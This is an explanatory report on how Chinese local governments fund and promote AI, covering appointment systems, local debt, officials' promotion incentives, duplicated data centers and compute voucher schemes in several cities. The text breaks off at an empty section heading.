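# Local governments and AI development in China, and whether Beijing can slow it

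## How central and local governments share control over AI policy in China

Local governments in China pay for and promote much of the country's AI industry. Provinces, cities and counties subsidize AI companies, buy stakes in them, cover part of their computing bills and compete to host data centers. The national leadership in Beijing wants China to lead in AI and leaves much of the work to these governments, though since 2025 it has warned them against copying one another and building capacity that nobody uses. Whether Beijing can restrain local officials, and whether it could slow AI development, depends a good deal on who appoints local leaders and where local governments get their money.

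### Levels of government and appointment from above

China is a unitary state, so its provinces have no reserved powers, unlike American states. The Asia Society's *Provincial Leaders* (2024) counts 31 province-level units on the mainland, 333 prefecture-level units (mostly cities that also govern the surrounding countryside), 2,852 county-level units and 39,862 townships. All of these are local governments. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing are cities with the rank of provinces.

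At each level, a Communist Party committee has authority over the government. The Party secretary who heads the committee outranks the governor or mayor, who is normally a deputy secretary. So when a city considers backing an AI project, the Party secretary makes the final decision and the mayor's government carries it out.

Higher Party committees choose the leaders of the level below, using lists of the posts they control. The Party borrowed this system, known as nomenklatura, from the Soviet Union. According to RANE's *Watching the Watchers* (2015), committees could fill posts two ranks down until 1984, and since then they have usually been limited to one. The Asia Society says the Party's Central Organization Department in Beijing vets governors, vice governors and all members of a province's Party standing committee, while the province decides on the officials it manages itself. Provincial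 leaders therefore choose the mayor of an ordinary city, and Beijing influences the choice only through them.

Kostka and Nahm, in *Central–Local Relations*, describe the arrangement as local autonomy under central control. The central government retains control over appointments and promotions but delegates most of the work of governing to local governments, including providing public services and enforcing laws.

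### Why a province can ignore a ministry

Ministers in Beijing and provincial governors hold equal rank, as Burns set out in a study of the nomenklatura. Units of equal rank cannot issue binding orders to each other, so a ministry can publish a guideline and press a province to follow it, but cannot order the governor to comply.

At lower levels of government, the same problem arises when an agency has two bosses. Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight* gives the example of a city's environmental bureau, which reports to the provincial bureau and the national ministry but also works under the mayor. The bureau faces conflicting demands when the mayor wants a factory and the ministry wants clean air.

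The Party center outranks every province and can remove provincial leaders. The State Council, China's cabinet, also ranks above provincial governments. A ministry that needs provinces to obey therefore tries to get one of these bodies to give the order on its behalf. But some provincial leaders are very senior. Since 2007 the Party secretaries of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong (the province that contains Shenzhen) have consistently sat on the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen members, so they outrank ministers. These three places are also among those with the most AI companies.

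Although Xi Jinping has centralized power, Jaros and Tan argue in *Provincial Power in a Centralizing China* that successive reorganizations have in many ways strengthened the provinces as gatekeepers between Beijing and the cities. A central instruction on data centers reaches a county only after provincial officials have interpreted it.

### Taxes, land and hidden debt

Beijing's control over money is less clear-cut than its control over careers. Government revenue fell from more than 30 percent of GDP in 1978 to about 10 percent in the mid-1990s, as market competition reduced the profits of the state companies that had funded the planned economy. The tax reform of 1994 reversed the fall. Caixin's *A New Round of Fiscal and Tax Reforms* (2025) explains that the reform greatly increased the central government's revenue but left local governments with a large share of spending duties and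 little financial autonomy.

The mismatch between local governments' revenue and spending has persisted. Christine Wong's *From growth engine to fiscal drag* puts the local share of revenue at about 55 percent and the local share of budget spending at 85 percent. Transfers from Beijing are supposed to cover the difference, but they fall short even though they have used up all of the central government's own revenue since 2022. When a Ministry of Finance think tank surveyed 521 counties and cities in 2022, most admitted to leaving a considerable portion of their policy mandates unmet for lack of funds. Some of what looks like local defiance of Beijing is probably due to this lack of money.

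Cities also had to build infrastructure. Local governments carry out and finance some 80 percent or more of China's infrastructure investment, but before 2015 they had no general legal right to borrow for it. They could raise money from land, because urban land in China belongs to the state and local governments sell developers the right to use it. By Wong's figures, receipts from these sales peaked in 2021 at 8.7 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of the money local governments had at their disposal.

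Local governments also used land to get around the borrowing ban, through local government financing vehicles. These are companies that local governments own and use to borrow and build on their behalf, often outside the official budget. APARC's *When the Storm Hit* describes how a government gives its company cheap land, which the company pledges as collateral for bank loans and bonds. Preparing land and selling it to developers brings in further revenue, and the scheme works as long as land keeps selling.

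Hidden debt is borrowing that a local government is expected to repay but does not count in its official debt. Estimates of its size vary widely. China Leadership Monitor's *Broke But Not (Yet) Bankrupt* reports Finance Minister Lan Fo'an's figure of 14.3 trillion yuan for the end of 2023, while an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that Wong cites puts the debt of financing vehicles at 66 trillion yuan in 2024. Most of the gap exists because the ministry counts only what it recognizes as hidden government debt, whereas the IMF counts all of the vehicles' debt, including some that they might repay from their own business income. The IMF also calculates that total local debt rises from 84 to 92 percent of GDP when government guidance funds are included. These are state-sponsored investment funds through which local governments buy stakes in companies.

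Land revenue fell again in 2025 in 17 of the 25 regions covered by Caixin's *China's Local Fiscal Recovery Hides Scramble to Plug Budget Holes* (2026), and local governments turned to raising cash from state-owned assets. Beijing has responded since late 2024 by letting them swap hidden debt for official bonds at lower interest. This makes the debt cheaper and easier to see but does not cancel it. Official local debt rose from 40.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 54.8 trillion two years later, according to Caixin's *As China's Hidden Local Debts Shrink, a New Challenge Emerges* (2026). Caixin's *China Plans Fiscal Overhaul to Fix Crisis in Local Government Finance* (2025) reports that a wider overhaul, due by 2029, would give local governments more financial autonomy and move more spending to the central government.

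Local governments badly need an industry such as AI to replace property, but they have little ordinary budget money to spend on one, which makes investment funds, financing vehicles and corporate partners attractive.

### Who handles AI in Beijing

The State Council issues the major development plans, and several agencies below it divide up the work. The analyst Matt Sheehan gives a useful overview of these agencies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, but warns that turf wars inside the bureaucracy are very hard for outsiders to see.

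The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, approves large projects and has planned the national computing network since before the current AI boom. After the release of ChatGPT, China's leaders apparently also assigned it to coordinate AI policy across ministries. They never announced this role, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, sits under the NDRC and promotes the use of data in the economy. It took over some powers from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which had focused on regulating data.

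The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main AI regulator. It runs a system of mandatory registration and pre-deployment testing for AI models, which it built mostly to keep AI output within China's political censorship rules. Over the past two years or so, it and its subordinate bodies have also begun to address other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which gives it more influence than its formal rank suggests.

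The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and industry. It leads policy on industrial uses of AI, sets data center standards and does much of the technical work behind the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology, once the lead agency for AI plans, now mostly advises the leadership on science strategy and funds large research projects.

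Of these agencies, the NDRC comes closest to monitoring what cities spend on AI, through its powers over projects and funding, but none was set up mainly for that purpose.

### Central AI policy from 2025 to the 2026–2030 plan

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said China must gain superiority in AI, master high-end chips and basic software, and direct the technology toward applications. He called for overall planning of computing infrastructure. He also warned of unprecedented risks and wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

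Four months later, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which focuses on adoption. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) to pass a 70 percent penetration rate by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it does not explain how it would measure either figure. It set no comparable target for how capable Chinese models should become, though the plan supports very large computing clusters and better model training. The State Council addressed the plan to every provincial government and ministry, which gets around the problem that ministries and provinces hold equal rank. It put the NDRC in charge of coordination and told all regions to "tailor implementation to local conditions."

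Local officials can read that last instruction as permission to skip AI projects that make no sense for them, or as a request to find a local version of everything. Central agencies meanwhile wrote plans for particular sectors. The manufacturing plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

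China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026–2030 on March 12, 2026, and Xinhua published the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* the next day. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the plan calls for faster development of the national computing hubs, feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters," and research into paths toward general AI. But the same chapter also calls for "orderly development" of computing infrastructure and says suitable regions should expand capacity only "moderately." A later chapter on investment tells governments to avoid building too far ahead of need. The plan also promises a risk management system that covers the whole life of an AI system.

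Together, these documents call for more AI and computing power with less duplication, but not for slower progress.

### What an AI data center contains and how officials count it

An AI data center is a building full of racks, the metal cabinets that hold servers. Each AI server has several accelerators, often eight, which are chips that do vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Fast network links connect the servers so thousands of chips can train one model together. Storage, power equipment and cooling fill much of the remaining space. Chinese officials call such a facility an intelligent computing center to distinguish it from data centers with general-purpose servers. They state its capacity in PFLOPS, or P, where one P is a quadrillion (10^15) calculations per second. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, peaks at about 0.3 P with 16-bit numbers, so a 1,000 P center would need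 roughly 3,200 of them.

At a June 2026 press conference, an NDRC spokesperson said national intelligent computing capacity had reached 1.882 million P at the end of March, 2.5 times the level a year earlier (China.com.cn, *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026). That equals about six million A100s if officials counted in 16-bit arithmetic. The spokesperson did not state the precision, which matters because many chips run about twice as fast when each number has half as many bits.

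Such totals also count what chips could do at full speed, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and they count scattered chips the same as concentrated ones. A hundred centers of 100 P each add up to the same 10,000 P as one big cluster, but they are far less useful for training a single large model because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

### Curbing waste and slowing AI are different tasks

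"Can Beijing control AI development?" runs together two questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether Beijing can stop wasteful local projects, which would require restraining thousands of local officials and the companies they own. Central leaders have said they want restraint, so the test is whether localities comply by building fewer redundant data centers and making better use of the ones they have.

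For Beijing, slowing the development of more capable AI would mean slowing the training of frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. This training needs very large amounts of computing power, which few organizations have. Local subsidies for computing time mostly help small companies train specialized models, while a handful of national champions dominate access to advanced clusters, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Beijing would first have to decide that it wants to slow these national champions, and then restrain companies that it currently encourages.

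Curbing waste could even speed up frontier AI. If Beijing blocked a hundred small data centers and the chips and electricity went to a few large clusters instead, less money would be wasted and the leading developers would have more to train with. Failing to curb waste would not prove that Beijing is unable to slow frontier AI either, because a government that cannot stop counties from building empty server halls might still be able to give orders to a few well-known companies.

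The two tasks overlap in places. Local governments supply some AI developers with capital and computing power, so tight enough limits on local spending could slow those companies as a side effect. The five-year plan also provides for nationwide monitoring of computing power to match supply with demand. This monitoring could show Beijing where the largest training runs take place, depending on how much detail it collects.

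## Why local officials gain from promoting AI

Beijing asks local governments for more AI and less duplication, but officials can demonstrate the first much more easily than the second. A mayor can open a new data center and report it as an achievement, but has nothing to show for relying on a neighboring city's data center, even if that saves billions of yuan. Career rules and local finances both encourage officials to build, though researchers disagree about how much weight the Party gives economic results when deciding whom to promote.

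### From a central priority to a local project

On March 5, 2026, Xi Jinping, who sits in Jiangsu province's delegation to the national legislature, urged the province to lead the country in "new quality productive forces," Beijing's term for growth driven by new technology. The term has no unit of measurement, so local officials responded with things they could count. Two days later, as Baptista reported for Reuters, Jiangsu's governor announced that the province had more than 1,500 AI companies, ranked second in the country for computing capacity, and had registered 66 large AI models and 283 algorithms with regulators. The mayor of Yangzhou, a city in Jiangsu, cited 186 smart production lines and described new computing subsidies.

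After Beijing names a priority, provinces write it into their five-year plans and set numerical targets. All 31 provincial plans for 2026–2030 mention both AI and computing power, according to Economic Information Daily's *解码省级“十五五”规划纲要丨差异化布局 AI发展“一盘棋”初具雏形* (2026). Anhui is aiming for more than 48,000 petaflops of intelligent computing capacity. Shenzhen wants over 150,000 petaflops available in real time by 2030, according to United Daily News's *深圳十五五發展 聚焦AI終端應用*. Fujian plans an AI cluster worth 100 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Multiple localities of China announce plans to develop high-end, precision, advanced industries*.

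Cities and counties then receive these goals from above. On July 31, 2026, Chongqing's municipal government sent its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* to every district and county it governs. The city aims for the core industries of its "intelligent economy" to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030 and for more than 90 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents, which is also the State Council's national target for 2030.

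Targets also tend to grow as they pass to lower levels of government. A province has reason to give its cities targets that add up to more than its own, in case some fall short, and each city can do the same with its counties. At the end of 2025, Xi complained about officials raising targets at each level, according to Sing Tao Headline's *中国观察：地方换届 整顿领导干部* (2026).

Officials at the lowest level of government need projects that can meet their targets. *全国500座智算中心*, by the commentary account Saige Dadao (2026), argues that data centers meet this need. Beijing wants self-reliance in computing, which a county cannot deliver by the end of the year, but a county can put up a building. Officials can then report the total investment, the number of racks and the computing power in PFLOPS, and invite reporters to the opening. Companies that rent computing power care about other things, such as the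 hourly price of a chip and whether a large cluster runs without breaking down. A local government can therefore meet its target with a center that few customers want.

Saige Dadao says superiors score officials on racks and PFLOPS, but cites no assessment rules that show this. The account is plausible because the published plans contain such numbers and Jiangsu's governor chose to report them. It is hard to establish how much the numbers count in any one official's review, because Party committees keep those reviews confidential.

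### The promotion tournament and its critics

The best-known explanation for this behavior is the promotion tournament. According to this theory, a higher Party committee compares officials of the same rank on measurable results, above all economic growth, and promotes those who do best. A mayor whose city grows by 6 percent would therefore lose to the mayor of a neighboring city that grows by 7 percent.

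This gives officials a reason to copy one another. A mayor without an AI park falls behind if a rival city's park succeeds, but if both cities build parks and both fail, neither mayor falls behind the other. Leaving the industry to whichever city suits it best would save money, but it would give that city's leaders an advantage.

Cities compete openly over rank. By 2024, Ningbo's economy had grown to 98 percent the size of Nanjing's, and the two were competing for tenth place among Chinese cities, according to HK01's *中國GDP萬億城市增至29城 內媒：未來五年「2萬億」級別加速擴容*. Nanjing pulled further ahead in 2025. Hefei has made moving up the national ranking an explicit goal for 2030. This competition doesn't prove that rank decides officials' careers, which researchers have tried to test.

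*Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, provides the classic evidence. It tracks whether 254 Party secretaries and governors who served in 28 provinces between 1979 and 1995 were promoted, stayed at the same level or left office. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to see their careers end. Average growth over a leader's time in office predicted the outcome better than growth in a single year, which makes sense if superiors try to discount luck.

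But growth could predict promotion without causing it. An official with powerful friends might be posted to a booming province, or receive more investment from the central government there, and later be promoted because of those friends.

Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu challenged the theory in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They studied how officials ranked in the Central Committee, the elite Party body of a few hundred members. The Party does not publish a full ranking, but it lists the committee's alternate (non-voting) members by the number of votes they received. The researchers used these lists and members' biographies to estimate the rest of the ranking statistically. They found no evidence that strong growth earned officials a higher rank at any of the post-reform Party congresses they examined. Ties to top leaders, education and the amount of revenue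 an official's province collected did matter.

The two studies can both be right, since one measures movement out of provincial posts and the other measures standing within the Party elite. But Shih, Adolph and Liu's results make it hard to believe that officials reach the top through economic growth alone.

Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan offered a way to reconcile the evidence in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018). They compared Party secretaries and government heads appointed between 1999 and 2007 in provinces, prefectures and counties. After accounting for political connections, they found that economic performance mattered more at lower levels than at higher ones. They argue that the Party can safely reward competence in counties because a capable county chief poses no threat to national leaders, but that loyalty matters more closer to the top, where a capable rival is dangerous.

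Visible economic results are therefore probably quite valuable to a county chief. A prefecture has eight or nine county-level units on average, few enough for prefecture leaders to compare directly. A chief who announces an AI data center stands out, even if the county has no AI companies to use it. Dong'e County in Shandong, for example, planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing center, according to Saige Dadao.

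A provincial secretary gains less from an extra point of growth and more from looking loyal. Supporting AI also helps the secretary look loyal, because Xi has personally called for China to lead in AI. Showing that the province has taken up his priority may be enough, whether or not a particular center makes money, and discouraging cities from supporting AI would carry some risk.

Applying these findings to AI is an inference, because all three studies cover careers from before Xi took power in 2012 and none measures whether AI projects help officials get promoted. The studies suggest that officials at different levels could support the same data center for different reasons, which would make their support harder to end by changing a single rule.

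### Tax revenue, land and the safety of following Beijing

Local governments also hope that AI will bring in tax revenue. They generally keep half of the value-added tax and 40 percent of the corporate income tax. A city that lures an AI company from its neighbor therefore gains revenue even if the move adds nothing to the national economy. If collecting more revenue helps provincial leaders rise, as Shih, Adolph and Liu found, leaders who want promotion have another reason to seek it.

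A data center brings in little tax. It employs few people once it is running, and its owner can deduct the value-added tax paid on servers from later tax bills. Many young AI companies also have no profit to tax. Local officials are betting that cheap computing power will attract other businesses that will pay tax. An AI park could also raise the value of nearby land, which appeals to officials whose land revenue has collapsed, but only if companies come.

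AI also could not soon replace the land-sale revenue that local governments have lost. Chongqing's target of 250 billion yuan is for the size of an industry, and the city would receive only a small part of that in taxes.

Central funding is a more immediate reward. Beijing gives grants, permission to borrow and pilot-zone titles to places whose projects fit national priorities, so a city that leaves AI out of its plan may find it harder to apply for them later. In *壹快评｜257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？*, Qin Xin'an (2026), an editor at the financial news group Yicai, suggests that local governments face real pressure to join in when the center names an industry and investors become excited about it. Even keeping up on paper may help a city, because holding back could hurt it in the next competition for resources and the next performance assessment.

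Following a named priority is also politically safe. If a mayor's AI center fails alongside a hundred others, the mayor can point to central documents that encouraged it. A mayor who refused to build one, and then saw AI transform a neighboring city, would have to explain that decision alone. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that investment managers who worry about their reputations may similarly follow the crowd against their own judgment, because a mistake hurts a manager's reputation less when others make it too.

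### How much cities copy Beijing and one another

Yicai's urban research institute examined 291 city plans for 2026–2030, nearly all that exist. Saige Dadao, citing the institute, reports that 119 cities, or about 41 percent, named AI among the industries they want to develop. AI ranked fourteenth. The low-altitude economy, which covers drones, air taxis and other small aircraft, ranked first with 257 cities. Qin discusses the same study for Yicai and also gives the figure of 257, but not the AI count, so of these two sources, only Saige Dadao gives the figure of 119.

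Every province mentions AI, but only 119 cities name it as a target industry, which is a stronger commitment. That count probably understates how many cities are putting money into AI, because a city can build an AI data center and list it as infrastructure, or subsidize AI in its factories and call it manufacturing.

The low-altitude economy shows how fast such priorities can spread. Only 23 cities included it in their plans for 2021–2025, and the number grew elevenfold after the central government began promoting the industry. The institute compared old and new plans for 285 cities and found that the average city had replaced nearly half its list of industries in five years, dropping about eight and adding about eight others. Local economies do not change that quickly, and cities most often named food processing and farming as their current main industries.

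A local government can list an industry in its plan without spending anything, and some of these entries will never lead to a project. Qin worries that governments will go on to commit money, land and tax breaks to the industries they list. By then, a city that chose badly will also have missed the chance to support an industry that suits it better.

Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu found similar patterns in a much larger set of documents. For *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (2025), they used large language models to analyze about three million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. They identified which industries each government supported and with what tools, then traced how policies moved down from the center and spread between regions. They list overcapacity and a poor geographical spread of industry as possible harms. Their data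 end before the current AI boom, so they show a habit that governments had already formed and have since applied to AI.

Chinese state media describe local plans more favorably, as a sensible division of labor. Economic Information Daily notes that Hebei, which hosts one of the national data center clusters, mentions computing power more often than any other province. Guangxi, on the border with Vietnam, wants to build an AI cooperation center with Southeast Asia. In Global Times, the economist Li Chang'an concedes that local plans overlap but says that each draws on local strengths. In CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth*, Chen Ling of Johns Hopkins University says that similar local waves follow every national one, but she thinks places still develop their own character over the long run.

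All 31 provincial plans mention computing power, but only 23 mention chips, apparently because making chips takes expertise that many provinces lack. Any city with land, electricity and a loan can buy and run servers, so duplication is more likely in data centers than in harder parts of the industry such as chipmaking.

Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, told CNA that local rivalry produces pressure and innovation, and that the problem is having too many unqualified players in the same field. Beijing would presumably like to keep the rivalry and remove the weakest entrants, but that is difficult when each entrant's leaders have their own reasons to keep competing.

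Shanghai is trying to solve the problem within its own borders. Its government has assigned 25 leading industries to its districts and concentrated AI in two districts, Pudong and Xuhui, as Jin Yezi of Yicai reports in *上海重构产业地图逻辑，市区协同布局万亿级赛道* (2026). Shanghai can press a district to keep to its assigned industries because it manages the careers of district leaders. Beijing has no such direct control over the mayor of an ordinary city, whom the province appoints.

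### A three-year term and an eight-year bill

Local leaders formally serve five-year terms, but many move on sooner. An invented example shows why this matters.

Suppose a city's Party secretary, who will stay for three years, approves an AI data center costing 5 billion yuan. The city contributes 1 billion. A local government financing vehicle borrows the other 4 billion at 4 percent interest, and the construction budget covers interest until the end of year three. The vehicle must repay the loan in equal installments over years four to eight, after which the chips are worthless. The center sells only a third of its capacity, which brings in 500 million yuan a year, and costs 200 million yuan a year to run.

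| Years | What happens | What the secretary gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city approves the project and breaks ground | Reports 5 billion yuan of new investment | The city and the lender put up the money |
| 2–3 | Contractors install the servers and the center opens | Reports racks and PFLOPS, then moves to a higher post | The construction budget covers interest |
| 4–8 | Sales fall far short of costs | Works elsewhere and keeps the promotion | The vehicle, and behind it the city, must find about 600 million yuan a year |

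In year four, the vehicle owes 800 million yuan in principal and 160 million in interest, plus 200 million in running costs. After 500 million in sales, it is 660 million short. The annual shortfall shrinks slightly as interest falls, and totals 2.98 billion yuan by the end of year eight. The project has then lost nearly 4 billion yuan, including the city's original contribution and ignoring any value left in the land and building.

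If the center had sold all its capacity, sales would have been 1.5 billion yuan a year and the project would have made a profit of about 1 billion. The secretary would have received the same credit at the end of year three, because profitable and unprofitable data centers look alike when promotions are decided.

The next secretary inherits the unpaid costs. Paying them means cutting other spending or borrowing more, and it earns little praise because a predecessor gets the credit for the center. Neglecting them and starting a new project may look better. Residents can end up with poorer services, and contractors with unpaid invoices. If the debt grows too large, the city may ask Beijing for help, which spreads the cost to people who had no say in the project.

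Liuzhou, a city in Guangxi, had a similar experience with urban railways. Its Party secretary began building them in 2016, and two years later the city planned seven lines totaling 226 kilometers. The borrowed money ran short, and construction began to halt in 2022, leaving rows of concrete pillars across the city, according to United Daily News's *執政偏差釀浪費 習近平要求全黨落實正確政績觀教育* (2026). The former secretary was punished in late 2024, eight years after work began. AI centers can go wrong faster than railways because chips lose value much sooner than tunnels.

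### Attempts to change how the Party assesses officials

The Party has known about this problem since at least December 2013, when its Organization Department told Party committees to stop ranking places by GDP and to include local debt when they assess officials. Committees were also to pursue officials for reckless borrowing even after they had left their posts. On paper, those rules already covered the secretary in the example.

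In 2026, the Party tried again with a campaign to teach officials the "correct view of performance" (*zhengjiguan*), meaning what should count as an achievement in office. It ran from late February to the end of July and focused on leaders at county level and above, especially Party secretaries. Xinhua's *创造经得起实践、人民、历史检验的实绩* (2026) reports that the leadership sent 12 guidance groups to 30 places and organizations, and that local authorities and other bodies sent 2,084 supervision teams of their own. The Party chose this timing because leadership posts from provinces down to townships were about to change hands.

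Xi contrasted lasting achievements with projects that officials build to improve their own image and that leave burdens behind. *始终以正确政绩观担当作为、履职尽责* (2026), from the overseas edition of People's Daily, reports that he warned local governments against blindly following trends and burning money on the industries of the future. In his February instruction for the campaign, he wrote that the Party had worked on the problem for years with some success, but that inspections still turned up many serious cases.

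When the campaign closed on August 24, Xi called for better "differentiated" assessment, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *习近平强调树立重实干重实绩的选人用人导向* (2026). This means judging places by measures that suit their circumstances, so that a farming county isn't held to the same standards as a port city. It could in principle weaken the promotion tournament, which depends on comparing officials on the same measures. But Party committees have to choose the new measures, and if they replace GDP with the number of AI companies or PFLOPS of computing power, officials will compete over those.

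Xi also wants to stop new leaders from ignoring their predecessors' obligations. This should help unpaid contractors and lenders, but it puts the burden on the successor and does little to deter the official who approved the project. An official planning to stay three years could even feel safer knowing that their successor will have to meet the obligations.

Xi still wants the Party to promote officials with outstanding results. That is reasonable, since the Party might otherwise reward loyalty alone or inaction. But it also encourages ambitious mayors to seek results that their superiors can see before the next round of appointments.

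There is little sign so far that the campaign changed this calculation. Chongqing issued its AI targets on the last day of July, as the campaign was winding down, and Shanghai's government published a plan for a trillion-yuan AI cluster on the day the campaign formally closed. These plans are weak evidence that the campaign failed, because large targets are not wasteful in themselves and the two cities are among the places best suited to AI. A better test would be whether officials who turned down unsuitable projects do well in the current round of appointments, but outsiders will struggle to observe this.

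On November 3, more than two months after the campaign ended, Ren Zhongbao, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-tech department, said that some places were still showing signs of following trends and crowding into the same fields. Zhu Yanran of Yicai reported in *事关万亿新兴支柱产业动向，发改委最新定调* (2026) that he was speaking about future industries such as quantum technology and robots with AI. Those are not data center projects, but the officials who choose them face the same incentives.

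## Local subsidies and compute vouchers

A city that wants to report a thriving AI industry needs companies to rent computing power and build products with it, and many local governments pay them to do so. The best-known payment is the compute voucher, a credit that covers part of a company's bill for rented computing power. The central government has encouraged the idea. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the NDRC included vouchers in its guidance for Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program launched in 2022 to place data centers in eight hub regions. In 2026, MIIT also began a campaign to make computing power affordable for small companies. Shanghai's data bureau cites the campaign in its call for suppliers, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026).

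### From application to payment

Shenzhen publishes separate rules for the companies that rent computing power and the suppliers that provide it, so its scheme is easy to follow from start to finish.

The city first approves suppliers. According to the Shenzhen science and technology innovation bureau's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025), a supplier must operate in Shenzhen, hold a telecom license and keep logs of computing use. It must also have at least 300 PFLOPS of computing capacity at 16-bit precision, roughly that of 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Any number of suppliers can join.

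A company then signs a contract with an approved supplier and applies for a voucher. The bureau's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) opens the scheme to companies, universities and research institutes in the city that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year renting AI computing power. They must use that power to train large models or test models during training. Applicants submit the contract, audited accounts and proof that the project leader and two key colleagues work full time in Shenzhen. The voucher covers up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent for companies less than a year old, and no applicant can receive more than 10 million yuan a year. The bureau has 60 working days to check the application, publish its proposed list of recipients for objections and issue the vouchers.

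The company pays its share of the bill, and the supplier claims the rest from the city after finishing the work. The bureau's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) requires the supplier to submit invoices, bank records and interim results from the training. The city applies the percentage to the final bill, so a company that uses less computing power than planned receives less support. Suppliers could file claims from March 13 to April 13, 2026, and the bureau again had 60 working days to process them.

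In other places, such as the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone known as E-Town, the company pays the whole bill and gets some of it back later. Companies there could apply for help with computing power used from January to June 2026 only between August 31 and September 20, according to the zone's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). A company that paid a bill at the end of January had to wait seven months to apply. That delay is hard on a startup that is short of cash, whereas under Shenzhen's method the data center waits for the money.

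Paying half of a bill also invites fraud. A data center and a startup could sign a 4 million yuan contract for computing power worth 2 million. The city and the startup would each pay 2 million, and the data center could secretly refund the startup. To prevent this, all the schemes described here require the two parties to be unrelated. Beijing's city government also wants contract prices to match the market. *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a notice from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, includes forms on which companies are asked to list every training job, with the number of chips and the start and end times to the second. The sample form shows a company that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used 88 percent of the time it paid for. Reviewers can compare such entries with the original computer logs.

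### Rates, caps and budgets

| Scheme | Maximum share of the bill | Maximum per company | Budget | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing (city) | 10 to 50 percent, by category | 300,000 to 30 million yuan | No total in the 2026 terms | Covered computing used from September 2025 to March 2026 |
| Beijing (E-Town) | 30 percent | 20 million yuan a year | 100 million yuan a year | Took applications in March and again until September 20 |
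| Shanghai | 30 percent | No general cap in the 2025 announcement | 600 million yuan announced in 2025 | Four application rounds planned |
| Shenzhen | 50 percent; 60 percent for new companies | 10 million yuan a year | Part of the city's research budget | Accepts contracts signed up to December 31 |
| Jiangxi (province) | 20 percent | 1 million yuan a year | Annual limit, set by the province | In force since August 6 |

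All five schemes operated in 2026, but how much a company gets depends heavily on what its local government wants to promote. In its *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), Beijing's economy and information technology bureau reserves the 50 percent rate for a special class of research institutions working in fields such as robotics and AI for science. Companies with large projects on official priority lists can get 20 percent, up to 5 million yuan. A company whose only qualification is a newly registered model gets 10 percent, up to 300,000 yuan. The bureau limits support from all levels of government to half the cost of a contract. It also excludes equipment that national agencies have called unsafe or advised against using, but does not name the equipment. Zhitongcaijing (2026) reported in July that Beijing planned to strengthen its support for vouchers.

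E-Town's budget would run out after five companies if each received the maximum. Shanghai has more to spend. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) lists 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power, 300 million for using AI models and 100 million for training data. In March 2026, GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) gave a figure of 1 billion yuan a year for computing alone. Since the three amounts in the 2025 announcement add up to 1 billion, the later figure may include all of them. On July 17, 2026, Shanghai also offered up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent computing power to build AI for industry, Yicai Global (2026) reported.

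Shenzhen has become more generous too. The bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) capped vouchers at 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. A year later, the cap was 10 million for all companies. Lin Yi, head of the city's AI industry office, said in February 2025 that the city and its districts would raise 4.5 billion yuan for all their AI policies that year, according to Huanqiu's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券* (2025). Under the bureau's checklist for the current round, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026), contracts qualify until the end of 2026.

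Inland governments offer less. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze River in Jiangxi province, has its own computing subsidies and electricity rewards, though Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026) give no rates in their article on the city. Its companies can also apply for provincial vouchers under Jiangxi's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026). The province normally accepts claims once a year. If approved claims exceed the budget, it can reduce everyone's percentage, so a company cannot know in advance how much it will get back. That makes it hard to plan a project around the voucher, which is more likely to reward companies that would have rented the computing power anyway.

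### A bill for 4 million yuan

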